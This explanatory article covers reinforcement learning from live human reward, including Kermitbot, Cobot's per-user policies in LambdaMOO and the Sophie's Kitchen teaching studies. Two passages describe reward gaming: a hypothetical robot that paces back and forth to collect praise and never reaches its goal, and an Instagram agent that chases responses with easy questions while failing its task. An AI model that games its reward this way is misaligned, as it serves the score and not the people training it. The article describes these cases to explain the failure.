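# Reinforcement learning from live human reward: methods, teachers' behaviour and limits

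## What it means for a person to supply the reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts step by step) learns from a running numerical score called reward. Usually a program computes that score, but in the research described below, a person supplies it by watching the agent and signalling approval or disapproval as it acts. The signal can take any form that a computer can turn into a number. Knox and Stone point out in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that it can be a button press, a spoken "yes" or "no", or even a facial expression.

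*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a simple example. A simulated frog robot called Kermitbot stands in a grid of 30 cells with walls between some of them. About every 800 milliseconds it tries to move one cell up, down, left or right; if it hits a wall, it stays put. One cell holds water, and the shortest route there from the start takes 19 moves. A trainer watches in a web browser and must teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible. The trainer cannot steer the robot, because the arrow keys do nothing during training. Pressing "/" rewards the robot's recent behaviour and makes the screen flash blue, while pressing "z" punishes it and makes the screen flash red. Several quick presses make a stronger signal than one.

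The learning algorithm receives +1 for each press of "/" and −1 for each press of "z", but the researchers did not tell the trainers these values. (In artificial intelligence, "reward" includes punishment, which is negative reward.) They also let the trainers decide what deserved a press. One trainer might approve every step in the right direction, while another might wait until the robot reached the water and then press "/" repeatedly.

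### The parts of reinforcement learning

The learning algorithm determines what a key press should change inside the robot, and most of the algorithms come from ordinary reinforcement learning, which involves no person. The *state* is the agent's current situation, which in the grid is the cell it occupies. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may name a single action or give each action a probability. After every action, the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

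An agent that cared only about its next reward would often do badly, so the usual aim is to maximise the *discounted return*, a weighted sum of all the reward still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.90 to the return. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it adds about 0.35, and with $\gamma = 0$ it adds nothing. Learning with a discount factor at or near 0 is called *myopic*.

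It also matters where the sum of rewards stops. Kermitbot's task in its ordinary form is *episodic*, and each episode ends when the robot reaches the water. The robot then starts again from the first cell, and reward it earns after that doesn't count towards the previous episode. In a *continuing* task, reward keeps accumulating without end.

Most algorithms estimate returns by means of a *value function*. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Once an agent has accurate action values for the best policy, choosing is easy, since it need only take the action with the highest value. Q-learning is a standard way of estimating those values from experience. The agent stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state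 and action, and after each step it corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, the step size $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the agent's previous one.

Suppose a Q-learning agent in the grid has a value of 0.4 for moving right from its present cell. It moves right, the trainer presses "/" once, giving a reward of 1, and the best action value in the new cell is 1.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the step appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9. The old value was 1.5 too low, and the agent closes half of that gap, so the new value is 1.15. If the trainer had pressed nothing, the reward would have been 0 and the step would have appeared to be worth 0.9. The value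 would still have risen, to 0.65, because the estimate includes reward from later steps. A fully myopic agent, with $\gamma = 0$, ignores later reward, so the same silence would have lowered its value for moving right from 0.4 to 0.2.

(An agent that always took the action with the highest current value might never discover a better one. Learners therefore commonly take a random action now and then, which researchers call exploration.)

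Another quantity, the *advantage*, measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If moving right is worth 2, moving up is worth 1, and the policy picks each half the time, then the state is worth 1.5 and moving right has an advantage of 0.5. If the agent then learns to always move right, and the two action values don't change, the state is worth 2 and the advantage of moving right falls to 0, because moving right is no longer better than what the agent already does.

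A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy directly by nudging the numerical parameters that set the probability of each action, so that actions with better results than usual become more likely and those with worse results less likely.

### Interactive shaping

Knox and Stone (2009) call teaching an agent a task through live human reward *interactive shaping*, and define the problem formally in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. An agent passes through a sequence of states and picks an action in each. A trainer, who watches the agent and understands some measure of good performance, occasionally sends it positive or negative numbers that correlate with the trainer's assessment of its recent actions. The agent must use this input alone to find the best policy it can, judged by that measure. Because the numbers need only correlate with the assessment, the definition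 allows for a trainer who makes mistakes or responds late. It also excludes any *task reward*, meaning reward that a program computes from the state of the task, so that the trainer has full control over what the agent learns.

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, for whom it meant training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. Many reinforcement-learning papers use it more narrowly, for adding extra reward to a task reward. Knox and Stone mean it in Skinner's sense. (Their early papers also call the signal "human reinforcement", and their later ones "human reward".)

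The most familiar alternative is demonstration, in which a person performs the task, often by remote control, and the agent learns to copy the recorded actions. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argue that demonstration demands more of the teacher. Some robots have more moving parts than a person can operate through a simple interface, and piloting a simulated helicopter takes an expert, whereas nearly anyone can tell when it is flying badly. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but can still give helpful comments. However, reward gives the agent less information than a demonstration of the right action. A press of "z" indicates only that something was wrong,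 so the agent has to find the better action by trying others.

People can also tell an agent what to do when a particular condition holds. This advice gives the agent more information than a key press, but the adviser has to know what went wrong, and trainers can often see that an agent has done badly without being able to say exactly why.

With a programmed reward, a person writes a formula in advance, such as −1 for every step until the robot reaches the water, and the computer applies it to every step. In interactive shaping, a person judges the agent's behaviour as it happens. In other methods, a person compares two recorded stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, so the judgement covers a whole stretch and comes after it is over.

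### The task objective and the learning objective

Knox and Stone separate two things that are easy to run together. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants the agent to do, and it is the standard by which the trainer will judge the result. The *learning objective* is the quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise, such as the discounted sum of human reward. The agent's designer chooses the learning objective. The task objective is in the trainer's head, and the agent has no access to it except through the key presses. (In experiments, researchers tell trainers what to teach, because otherwise they could not measure success.)

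An agent can therefore do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective. For example, a trainer might sensibly give +1 for every move that brings the robot closer to the water and 0 for any other move. Going straight there earns 19 points and ends the episode. But the robot could also alternate between stepping forward for +1 and stepping back for 0. After 40 moves it would have 20 points and could keep earning more. If the learning objective is the undiscounted sum of human reward, pacing back and forth is the better policy, and an agent that maximises this objective perfectly will never reach the water. This happens even when the algorithm works correctly, because it adds up rewards that the trainer meant only as confirmation that each move was in the right direction.

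A fully myopic agent that had learned from the same presses would walk straight to the water, since in every cell the forward move earns the highest immediate reward. So the fault lies in the combination of the trainer's strategy and the learning objective, rather than in either alone. Myopic learning has its own drawback, which Knox and Stone describe as forcing the trainer to micromanage. A burst of approval at the water doesn't teach a myopic agent how to get there. A real trainer would probably lose patience with the pacing robot and press the "z" key, but experiments would have to show whether that is enough to make the training succeed.

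This reflects a disagreement about what human reward is. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, noted that earlier systems let a person supply the reward and assumed that people would use it as the algorithms require. They tested that assumption with a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, hold that a human signal is better understood as a comment on the agent's behaviour than as a quantity for the agent to accumulate. The pacing robot is a good argument for their view when trainers reward each step, but a weaker one when trainers reward only the arrival, because that signal does mark a goal.

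### Why researchers wanted a person in the loop

Human reward was attractive largely for practical reasons. A trainer needs to be able to watch and judge behaviour, but doesn't need to know how to program. The trainer can also change the desired behaviour halfway through without rewriting anything. Some goals are also very hard to express as a formula. Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, had to learn which of its actions the members liked, and nobody could have specified their tastes in advance.

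Trial and error can also be impractical. A robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at learning to drive a mountain road, as Knox and colleagues remark, and faster processors will not make those attempts more practical. A person who sees trouble coming can shorten the process. Someone teaching an agent to play checkers can punish a move that will lose the game later, even if it loses no pieces now, whereas a program that scores only wins and losses gives no feedback until the game ends.

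Work on human reward drew on the example of animal training. People have trained animals to guide the blind, find mines in the ocean and detect explosives, and MacGlashan and colleagues call this an existence proof that simple positive and negative signals can teach complex behaviour. But a dog is a very capable learner before anyone trains it, so it does not follow that the same signals are enough for a table of Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues also complain that traditional reinforcement-learning algorithms have largely failed to benefit from the strategies of expert animal trainers. Knox and colleagues give an example of one such strategy, teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards the dog for approaching the wall. Once it does that reliably, the trainer saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up,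 so that approaching the wall eventually earns little or nothing.

A programmed reward normally arrives immediately after every action and follows a fixed rule. Human reward is late because people need time to react, and by then a fast agent may have taken other actions. It is also sparse, because trainers let many actions pass without comment, and their silence may mean that they are content, distracted or no longer training. Human reward drifts as the trainer's standards or mood change, and it tends to be more positive than negative, which is called *reward positivity*. It is also *policy-dependent*, meaning that it depends on how the learner has been behaving. A clumsy action may earn praise from a trainer who has seen the agent do worse, but criticism from one who has seen it do better.

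Some of these departures violate the mathematical assumptions of reinforcement learning as well as slowing it down. Because feedback is delayed, a signal may concern a state the agent has already left, so the reward no longer depends only on the present state and action, as a Markov decision process requires. If the trainer's standards change, the reward function changes too. Knox and colleagues observe that, strictly speaking, the agent then faces a different decision process from the one it started with.

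## Cobot: learning from many people in an online community

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. It takes the form of a mansion whose rooms and objects are created by its members. Everyone in a room shares one chat channel, where people can talk or type verbs to act on each other. If a user types "comfort buster", everyone in the room sees a line saying that the user comforts Buster. Members can also write new verbs, so the set of verbs changes from week to week.

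In September 1999 researchers at AT&T Labs connected Cobot to LambdaMOO, where it appeared to be an ordinary user. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users paid it little attention at first, directing about 3 of every 1,000 events in the room at it. The researchers then made Cobot keep statistics on who did what to whom, so that people could ask it who their most frequent playmates were or who behaved like them. Afterwards the figure was over 50, more than double that of the next most popular resident. Cobot could also chat in a limited way, by picking out sentences from long documents such as film scripts and the Unabomber's manifesto.

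This Cobot only reacted, with few exceptions such as greeting its regulars. The researchers wanted it to act on its own initiative without becoming a nuisance. They expected hand-written rules to become outdated quickly, so on 10 May 2000 they gave Cobot a reinforcement-learning system and let anyone in LambdaMOO reward or punish it.

### From a hug to a change in behaviour

At set intervals, a few minutes apart on average, Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four started a topic of conversation, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone shouts a phrase such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same way joins in. Cobot took the phrase from recent conversation, using a single noun for one action and a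 verb phrase for the other. It could also comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two people it had never seen interact. The ninth action was to stay silent, so that Cobot could learn to keep quiet.

Users trained Cobot with two new verbs, "reward" and "punish", which sent it a positive or a negative number. The researchers also counted as feedback some verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval. A hug was a weak reward and a spank was a weak punishment. Many users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from this. If a user repeated a signal, Cobot added the numbers together.

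Cobot attributed every signal to the most recent action it had taken on its own initiative, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. These actions were minutes apart, so people's reaction time hardly mattered, but a lot could happen in a busy chat room in between. Cobot went on answering questions and returning hugs throughout the experiment, because the researchers thought its popularity depended on this. If Cobot quoted the sports pages and then gave someone a witty reply, a hug for the reply counted as approval of the sports quotation. Isbell and colleagues acknowledge these misdirected signals as a source of noise. Silence must have been especially prone to them, since nobody could see that Cobot had just decided to say nothing.

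### A separate policy for each user

People in the Living Room wanted different things from Cobot, so the researchers had it learn a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone, rather than one policy for the whole community from everyone's pooled feedback. Cobot then combined the policies of whoever was in the room.

Each of these policies was linear. Cobot described the situation with a list of numbers called features, and for each feature it stored nine weights, one per action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present, and a negative weight made it less likely. The features included how active the user was, how many of the user's regular playmates were present, which kinds of verbs people had been using lately, which room Cobot was in, and whether there had been a recent roll call. One feature, the bias, was always 1 when the user was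 present, so its weights recorded which actions the user liked regardless of circumstances. All weights started at 0, so Cobot began with no preferences. A variant of a policy-gradient method adjusted the weights as feedback came in.

Isbell and colleagues give three reasons for having Cobot learn separately from each user. The first is that identity matters a great deal when people have different tastes. A single policy could have included features for who was present, but Cobot would then have had to discover from scarce feedback that these features were important. The second reason is speed. Roughly 250 users could each be present or absent, which gives far more combinations than Cobot could learn about from fewer than 700 training examples a month, and people would stop training an agent that didn't visibly respond. Finally, the researchers expected a few users to do a disproportionate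 share of the training, and didn't want those users to control how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

The Cobot team refers to *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) for the method of combining policies. Shelton, a member of the team, imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes and has a dial for each resident to reward its choices. One resident may habitually turn the dial twice as far as another. If the system simply adds up the rewards, that resident gets twice the influence for no good reason. Rewards from different people have no common scale, although it still makes sense to compare two rewards from the same person.

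Shelton therefore gives each person a fixed amount of voting power. The agent's policy is an average of the votes of the people present:

$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

Here $x$ is what the agent observes, $a$ is an action, and the sums run over the people present. The number $v_s(x,a)$ is the share of person $s$'s vote that goes to action $a$, and these shares add up to 1 over all actions. Similarly, $\alpha_s(x)$ is how much influence the person puts on situation $x$, and it adds up to 1 over all situations. Someone who cares a lot about one situation can concentrate influence there, but has less left for the others and can't get more votes by giving larger rewards.

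The algorithm casts these votes on people's behalf. It first estimates from past rewards which policy each person would like best and which situations matter most to that person. It then sets each person's votes to get that person the best result given everyone else's votes, and repeats this until no one's votes change. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own votes while everyone else's stay the same. Shelton infers that nobody could do better by misrepresenting their preferences, but that doesn't follow, because a false report could change other people's votes too.

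The algorithm stores preferences and recalculates the votes whenever someone enters or leaves, and Shelton gives an example of why this is necessary. Suppose one person wants only action 1, and another wants an even mixture of actions 1 and 2. The second person will vote entirely for action 2 to offset the first person's vote, and the agent will do each action half the time. If the first person then leaves and the agent keeps the old votes, it will do only action 2, even though the remaining person wants an even mixture.

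Working out each person's ideal policy and then averaging them can also go badly wrong. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent moves along a corridor with a one-way door at each end, and after passing through either door it has to go round to the middle again. One source rewards the agent for using the left door, and the other for using the right. Averaging the two ideal policies makes the agent choose left or right at random at every step in the corridor, so it wanders near the middle. Adding the rewards together doesn't help either, because the agent can then get the most reward by always using one door and ignoring the other source. Under Shelton's method, both sources concentrate most of their influence on the middle cell, where they disagree most. The agent picks a direction at random there and then goes straight to the door.

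Isbell and colleagues say only that Cobot chose from a "mixture" of the policies of the users present, and leave the details to Shelton. Cobot must have run some variant of the published algorithm, because that algorithm assumes a limited set of distinct observations and maximises average reward, while Cobot had continuous features and, according to Knox and Stone, a discount factor of 0.7. Simple averaging would probably have done less harm in a chat room than in the corridor anyway, since Cobot could take a roll call for one user and comment on the mood for another a few minutes later.

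Later work on learning from several trainers often starts from the problem that trainers can be unreliable. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, combine yes-or-no feedback from several unreliable trainers into a single reward, which was more accurate than majority voting in their tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) also describes a method that estimates each trainer's reliability while the agent learns. Both approaches make sense when there is a correct answer and trainers sometimes get it wrong. But Cobot's users disagreed because they liked different things, and a method that looked for a consensus might have treated the user with the most unusual taste as the least reliable.

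### Five months in the Living Room

The researchers logged everything from 10 May to 10 October 2000. In that time Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, about one every three and a half minutes, and 3,171 of them received at least one reward or punishment. That is about 5 percent. (Some of the rest probably had no audience, because Cobot also acted in its own home, where it was generally alone.)

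Of the 254 users who gave Cobot feedback, 218 responded to 20 or fewer actions each, and only 15 responded to 50 or more. Twenty responses spread over nine possible actions is about two per action, which is very little to learn from, especially when some of the responses weren't really about the action. For the vast majority of users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to uniform, giving all nine actions about the same probability. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most users gave too little feedback to reveal strong preferences, and may not have expressed any consistently.

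The authors describe two of the exceptions in detail, calling them User M and User S. They measure how strongly each policy favoured particular actions by its entropy, $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. Entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and, for nine actions, reaches a maximum of 2.2 when all are equally likely.

| | User M | User S | Uniform policy |
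|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the user rewarded or punished | 594 | 69 | – |
| Total feedback, ignoring sign | 607.63 | 105.93 | – |
| Most favoured kind of action | roll calls, 0.99 | social commentary, 0.38 | 0.11 for each action |
| Entropy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |

User M alone responded to almost one in five of all the actions that received any feedback. The entropy of User M's policy was 0.03, so low that nearly all the probability must have been on just one of the two roll-call actions. User S's policy was much less extreme, about as varied as an even choice among seven actions. User S's 69 responses still more than tripled the probability of social commentary. User S also gave stronger signals, about 1.5 units per action compared with User M's 1.0.

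When User M or User S came into the room, Cobot's choice of actions shifted significantly towards that user's preferences, and it returned to a more even mixture when they left. If Cobot had averaged User M's policy equally with one other person's uniform policy, it would have chosen User M's favourite action about 55 percent of the time. As the researchers intended, the other person would have kept some influence despite having trained Cobot far less.

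A few users' preferences seemed to depend on the situation. The researchers tested for this by measuring the angle between each feature's weight vector and the bias's weight vector. A small angle means that the feature mostly strengthens or weakens a preference the user already has, while a large one means that it changes which actions the user prefers. For User O, the angle was 40 degrees for a feature describing recent roll calls, and this user seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated itself. User P followed Cobot to its home and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room. These interpretations are plausible, but the researchers checked them only against their own informal observation of the users.

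### Why reward fell while Cobot learned

Cobot's average reward fell over time, both across all users and for User M and User S, whose preferences it had learned best. In most reinforcement-learning experiments, researchers show that an agent is learning by plotting a rise in its average reward.

People were giving Cobot less feedback overall, so the decline did not simply mean that they liked it less. Isbell and colleagues also plotted the total with the signs removed, which measures the amount of feedback, whether positive or negative, and this total fell too. If users had only switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it, the total would have held steady.

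The authors give two causes. The first is that users' tastes change. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and the authors had seen many features excite people at first and irritate them later, so even a perfect record of last month's preferences may be a poor guide to this month's. The second is that once Cobot was mostly doing what users wanted, they saw no need to keep praising correct actions or to punish the occasional mistake.

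An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a user likes one of Cobot's nine actions, is indifferent to the rest, and at first gives a reward of 1 whenever Cobot takes that action. If Cobot chooses uniformly at random, it earns an average of 0.11 per action. Later it takes the action the user likes 99 percent of the time, but the user rewards it only one time in twenty, so the average is 0.05. Cobot now does what the user likes about nine times as often, but its average reward has fallen by more than half.

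Average reward mixes how well the agent behaves with how often people comment. A good agent whose contented users rarely comment can have the same average as a mediocre one whose users comment often. This makes the agent hard for researchers to evaluate, and it can also affect learning. An algorithm that treats silence as a reward of 0 may gradually lower its value estimates for the actions that made the user content. Cobot's policies for Users M and S evidently survived the decline in feedback, but the risk is general, and MacGlashan and colleagues later designed COACH, an algorithm for feedback that changes as the agent improves.

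The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for either explanation of it. The authors admit that drift is hard to quantify, and their case for it rests mainly on their experience of LambdaMOO. Some of what looked like drift may also have been a stable preference that Cobot's features didn't capture. User O's dislike of repeated roll calls would have looked like a change of mind to any agent that didn't track recent roll calls.

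Isbell and colleagues call the records of Users M and S strong evidence for the second cause, because these users gave feedback less often even though Cobot had learned what they liked. But their feedback would also have declined if they had got bored with training. A better test is to make the agent perform worse on purpose and see whether people start responding again. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions a later experiment of this kind, in which trainers gave more feedback when the agent's behaviour got worse. That makes Isbell and colleagues' explanation more credible, although it doesn't rule out boredom among Cobot's users.

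### How much the experiment established

Isbell and colleagues had rejected average reward as a measure of whether Cobot had learned, so they compared two rankings of its nine actions. One ranked the actions by how much reward User M had given each, and the other by their probability in the policy Cobot had learned for User M. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, and User S's agreed very closely. This is good evidence that the algorithm worked despite the noise, but weaker evidence that users were pleased, because Cobot had learned the policy from those same rewards. Isbell and colleagues didn't report asking users whether they preferred the trained Cobot, or comparing it with a version that chose its actions at random.

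The researchers also acknowledged that nobody could repeat the experiment, since the people and their relationships were part of the set-up. The positive results come from a handful of users. In the first report, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) called these results "preliminary but compelling" and planned to add new actions to keep Cobot interesting. The results show that an agent can learn a strong and steady preference from a dedicated trainer in a very noisy setting, but they give much less reason to think that it can learn from casual users, who made up most of the community.

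A much larger field experiment two decades later had the comparisons that Cobot lacked. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran an agent on Instagram for eight months. It asked people questions about their photographs to improve a computer-vision model. The researchers cite Cobot, but they didn't expect strangers to give explicit rewards. They treated an informative answer as a sign that a question had been welcome, and over 236,000 interactions the proportion of questions that received one rose from 22 to 33 percent. The vision model's accuracy on a separate set of test questions, which didn't depend on people's willingness to respond, rose from about 18 to 39 percent.

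One comparison agent tried only to get answers. It achieved the highest response rate of all by settling on a small set of easy questions, such as what colour a shirt was, but the answers did not improve the vision model. People responded more and more to this agent while it was failing at its task, whereas Cobot's average reward fell while its behaviour got closer to what its trainers wanted.

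## How untrained people teach: the Sophie's Kitchen experiments

Isbell and colleagues could count the hugs and spanks that Cobot received, but they could rarely find out what users meant by them. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, of the MIT Media Lab, brought trainers into a laboratory, where they could log every signal and interview them afterwards. Thomaz and colleagues doubted that human reward fits the algorithm's assumptions that people comment only on what the agent has just done and that punishment is praise with the sign reversed.

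### A robot that has to learn to bake

The experiments used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, has a shelf, a table and an oven around it. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. The robot can turn left or right to face the next location, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on one in front of it. To bake a cake, it has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), gives one sequence that works, which takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which end the attempt and return everything to the shelf.

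The robot learns by ordinary Q-learning, with a step size of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, which is fairly low for such a long recipe. At the first of 28 actions, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is discounted to about 0.0004, so the robot needs useful signals along the way.

The trainer gives rewards with the mouse, dragging up to draw a green box for positive reward or down to draw a red one for negative. The size of the box sets the reward, from −1 to 1, and releasing the button sends it. The robot keeps moving while the trainer draws, and if two rewards arrive during one step, the program uses only the later one. The program also adds its own reward of −0.04 in every state short of the goal, −1 for a disaster and a positive amount for a cake. This is not quite interactive shaping in Knox and Stone's sense, because the trainer does not fully control the reward.

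Trainers could also direct a reward at a particular object by starting the drag on it, which the instructions described as saying "this is what I'm talking about". The learning algorithm still treated every reward as feedback on the robot's last step. The researchers included object rewards only to see what people would try to say with them.

### Rewarding what the robot should do next

Eighteen people from the campus community trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and their pay depended partly on how well the robot then baked by itself. Seventeen succeeded. They had no training in teaching robots, but not all of them were new to machine learning. On average, they rated their experience with it at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A software error cut four sessions short, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

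The instructions described the boxes as feedback, so object rewards should have concerned the object that the robot had just used. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half did. The researchers then looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf, because these could have only one sensible meaning. Leaving the bowl or tray there brings the robot no closer to a cake, so a positive reward for it can hardly be praise, but it does make sense as advice to pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such rewards. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early report with the same title as the thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal add that for more than half of the trainers, these rewards made up a substantial share of all bowl and tray rewards. In the interviews, many people said that they had been indicating which object the robot should use next.

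Q-learning has no way to take this advice, and a single update is enough to see what goes wrong. Suppose that early in training the robot picks up the flour and puts it straight back on the shelf. All five objects are on the shelf again. The trainer wants the robot to start with the bowl, so the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1. The program credits the reward to the last action, which was putting down the flour. If all the values are still 0, and leaving aside the penalty of 0.04, the update is

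$$Q(\text{holding flour at shelf},\ \text{put down flour}) \leftarrow 0 + 0.3\,[\,1 + 0.75 \times 0 - 0\,] = 0.3$$

Picking up the bowl, which is what the trainer wanted, still has a value of 0. The robot now has seven possible actions (five objects to pick up and two directions to turn), all equally valued, so it has a one in seven chance of choosing the right one. The error also spreads to the action of picking up the flour. The next time the robot does this, the action's value rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, because it leads to a state where putting the flour down has a positive value. The robot has therefore learned to pick up the flour and put it back.

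The count of 15 is a loose measure, since it includes anyone who rewarded an empty bowl or tray even once. The interface also let people point at objects, and pointing at a bowl is a natural way to ask for it. The study is good evidence that people want to give advice and will use a reward signal to do so if they can attach it to an object. It is much weaker evidence about how often people mean an ordinary reward, with no object attached, as advice.

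### More praise than punishment, and more of both over time

On average, 69.8 percent of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative reward even in the first quarter of their sessions, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that the robot had earned more praise as it improved. When rewards are mostly positive, a far-sighted agent can end up collecting praise endlessly, as the pacing Kermitbot did.

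The researchers suggest two explanations. Trainers may have been encouraging Sophie as they would encourage a person, and some said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. When a trainer punishes an action, Q-learning lowers the action's value only in that state, so nothing visible changes until the robot returns to it, which may take a long time. Praise takes just as long to show an effect, but a robot that simply carries on seems to have understood praise and ignored punishment.

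These explanations call for different remedies. If trainers want to encourage the robot, the designer can give them a separate signal for encouragement, which the robot doesn't treat as an evaluation of its actions. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that when trainers could direct a reward at the robot itself, the amounts of positive and negative reward evened out. That supports the first explanation, although the summary gives no figures. If trainers feel ignored, the robot needs to respond visibly to punishment, and Thomaz also tried this.

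Trainers also changed how they taught as they watched the robot. Feedback increased over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to tail off as it had with Cobot. Over whole sessions, people gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The settings were very different, since Cobot's users trained it on and off for months, if they felt like it, whereas Sophie's trainers had one session of perhaps half an hour and money at stake. Many trainers said they gave more reward once they realised it was helping. Some described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. Q-learning does look like this from outside, because the robot explores more or less at random during an attempt and the benefits show only when it starts again and passes through the same states.

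Many trainers tried object rewards at first and later stopped. They told the interviewers that these rewards "did not seem to be working", which they had noticed just by watching the robot, without access to the program. They were right, because the algorithm ignored the object.

That is encouraging, but Thomaz and colleagues point out that the timing is bad for the algorithm, because reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. They also base their explanation for the increase on what people said afterwards. Trainers may instead have had more to praise once the robot was doing more things right.

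### A separate channel for advice

Since people were trying to influence the robot's next choice, Thomaz and colleagues gave them a way to do it. In the new version, the robot pauses for 1.5 seconds before each action. During the pause, the trainer can right-click an object in front of the robot, which draws a yellow square on it. The program then picks at random from the actions that involve this object. If the trainer doesn't indicate an object, the program chooses by Q-values as before. After the robot acts, the trainer has a moment to draw a green or red box, and the program updates the action's value in the usual way.

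The yellow square affects only what the robot tries and does not change any Q-value. The trainer's reward then determines what the robot learns from the attempt. In the flour example, the trainer would put the yellow square on the bowl. Only one of the seven available actions involves the bowl, so the robot would pick it up, and a reward of +1 would raise the value of the correct action to 0.3.

In that situation guidance is effectively a command, even though the instructions said that players could not tell Sophie exactly what to do. At other times guidance leaves the robot some choice. If the robot is holding the flour in front of the bowl, a square on the flour lets it either add the flour to the bowl or put it down. Guidance can't indicate a direction, so it doesn't directly help with turning, which accounts for ten of the 28 actions in Thomaz's recipe.

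Eleven people trained Sophie with both reward and guidance, and Thomaz compared them with 17 who could give only reward. She also trained the robot herself, as an "expert", ten times with guidance and ten times without. In these sessions she shortened the task, for example by leaving out the stirring. The table gives averages. An attempt ends with either a cake or a disaster.

| | Players, reward only | Players, with guidance | Thomaz, reward only | Thomaz, with guidance |
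|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 28.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 152 | 93 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Failures before the first cake | 18.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 44 | 26 |

Players with guidance needed about half as many attempts and fewer than half as many actions as players without it. They also kept the robot in a smaller, more useful part of the kitchen's state space. It spent 72 percent of its time in states on a route to a cake that was at most a quarter longer than the shortest, compared with 60 percent without guidance.

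Of the 14 attempts that guidance saved, about eight were failures before the first cake, and most of the others were successes. Without guidance, the robot baked nearly ten cakes before training ended, compared with fewer than three with guidance. Players decided when the robot was ready, so some of this saving may reflect how soon they felt confident in it. Counting actions also leaves out the robot's waiting time. The 1.5-second pauses before 368 actions add up to about nine minutes, so the saving in time was probably smaller than the saving in actions.

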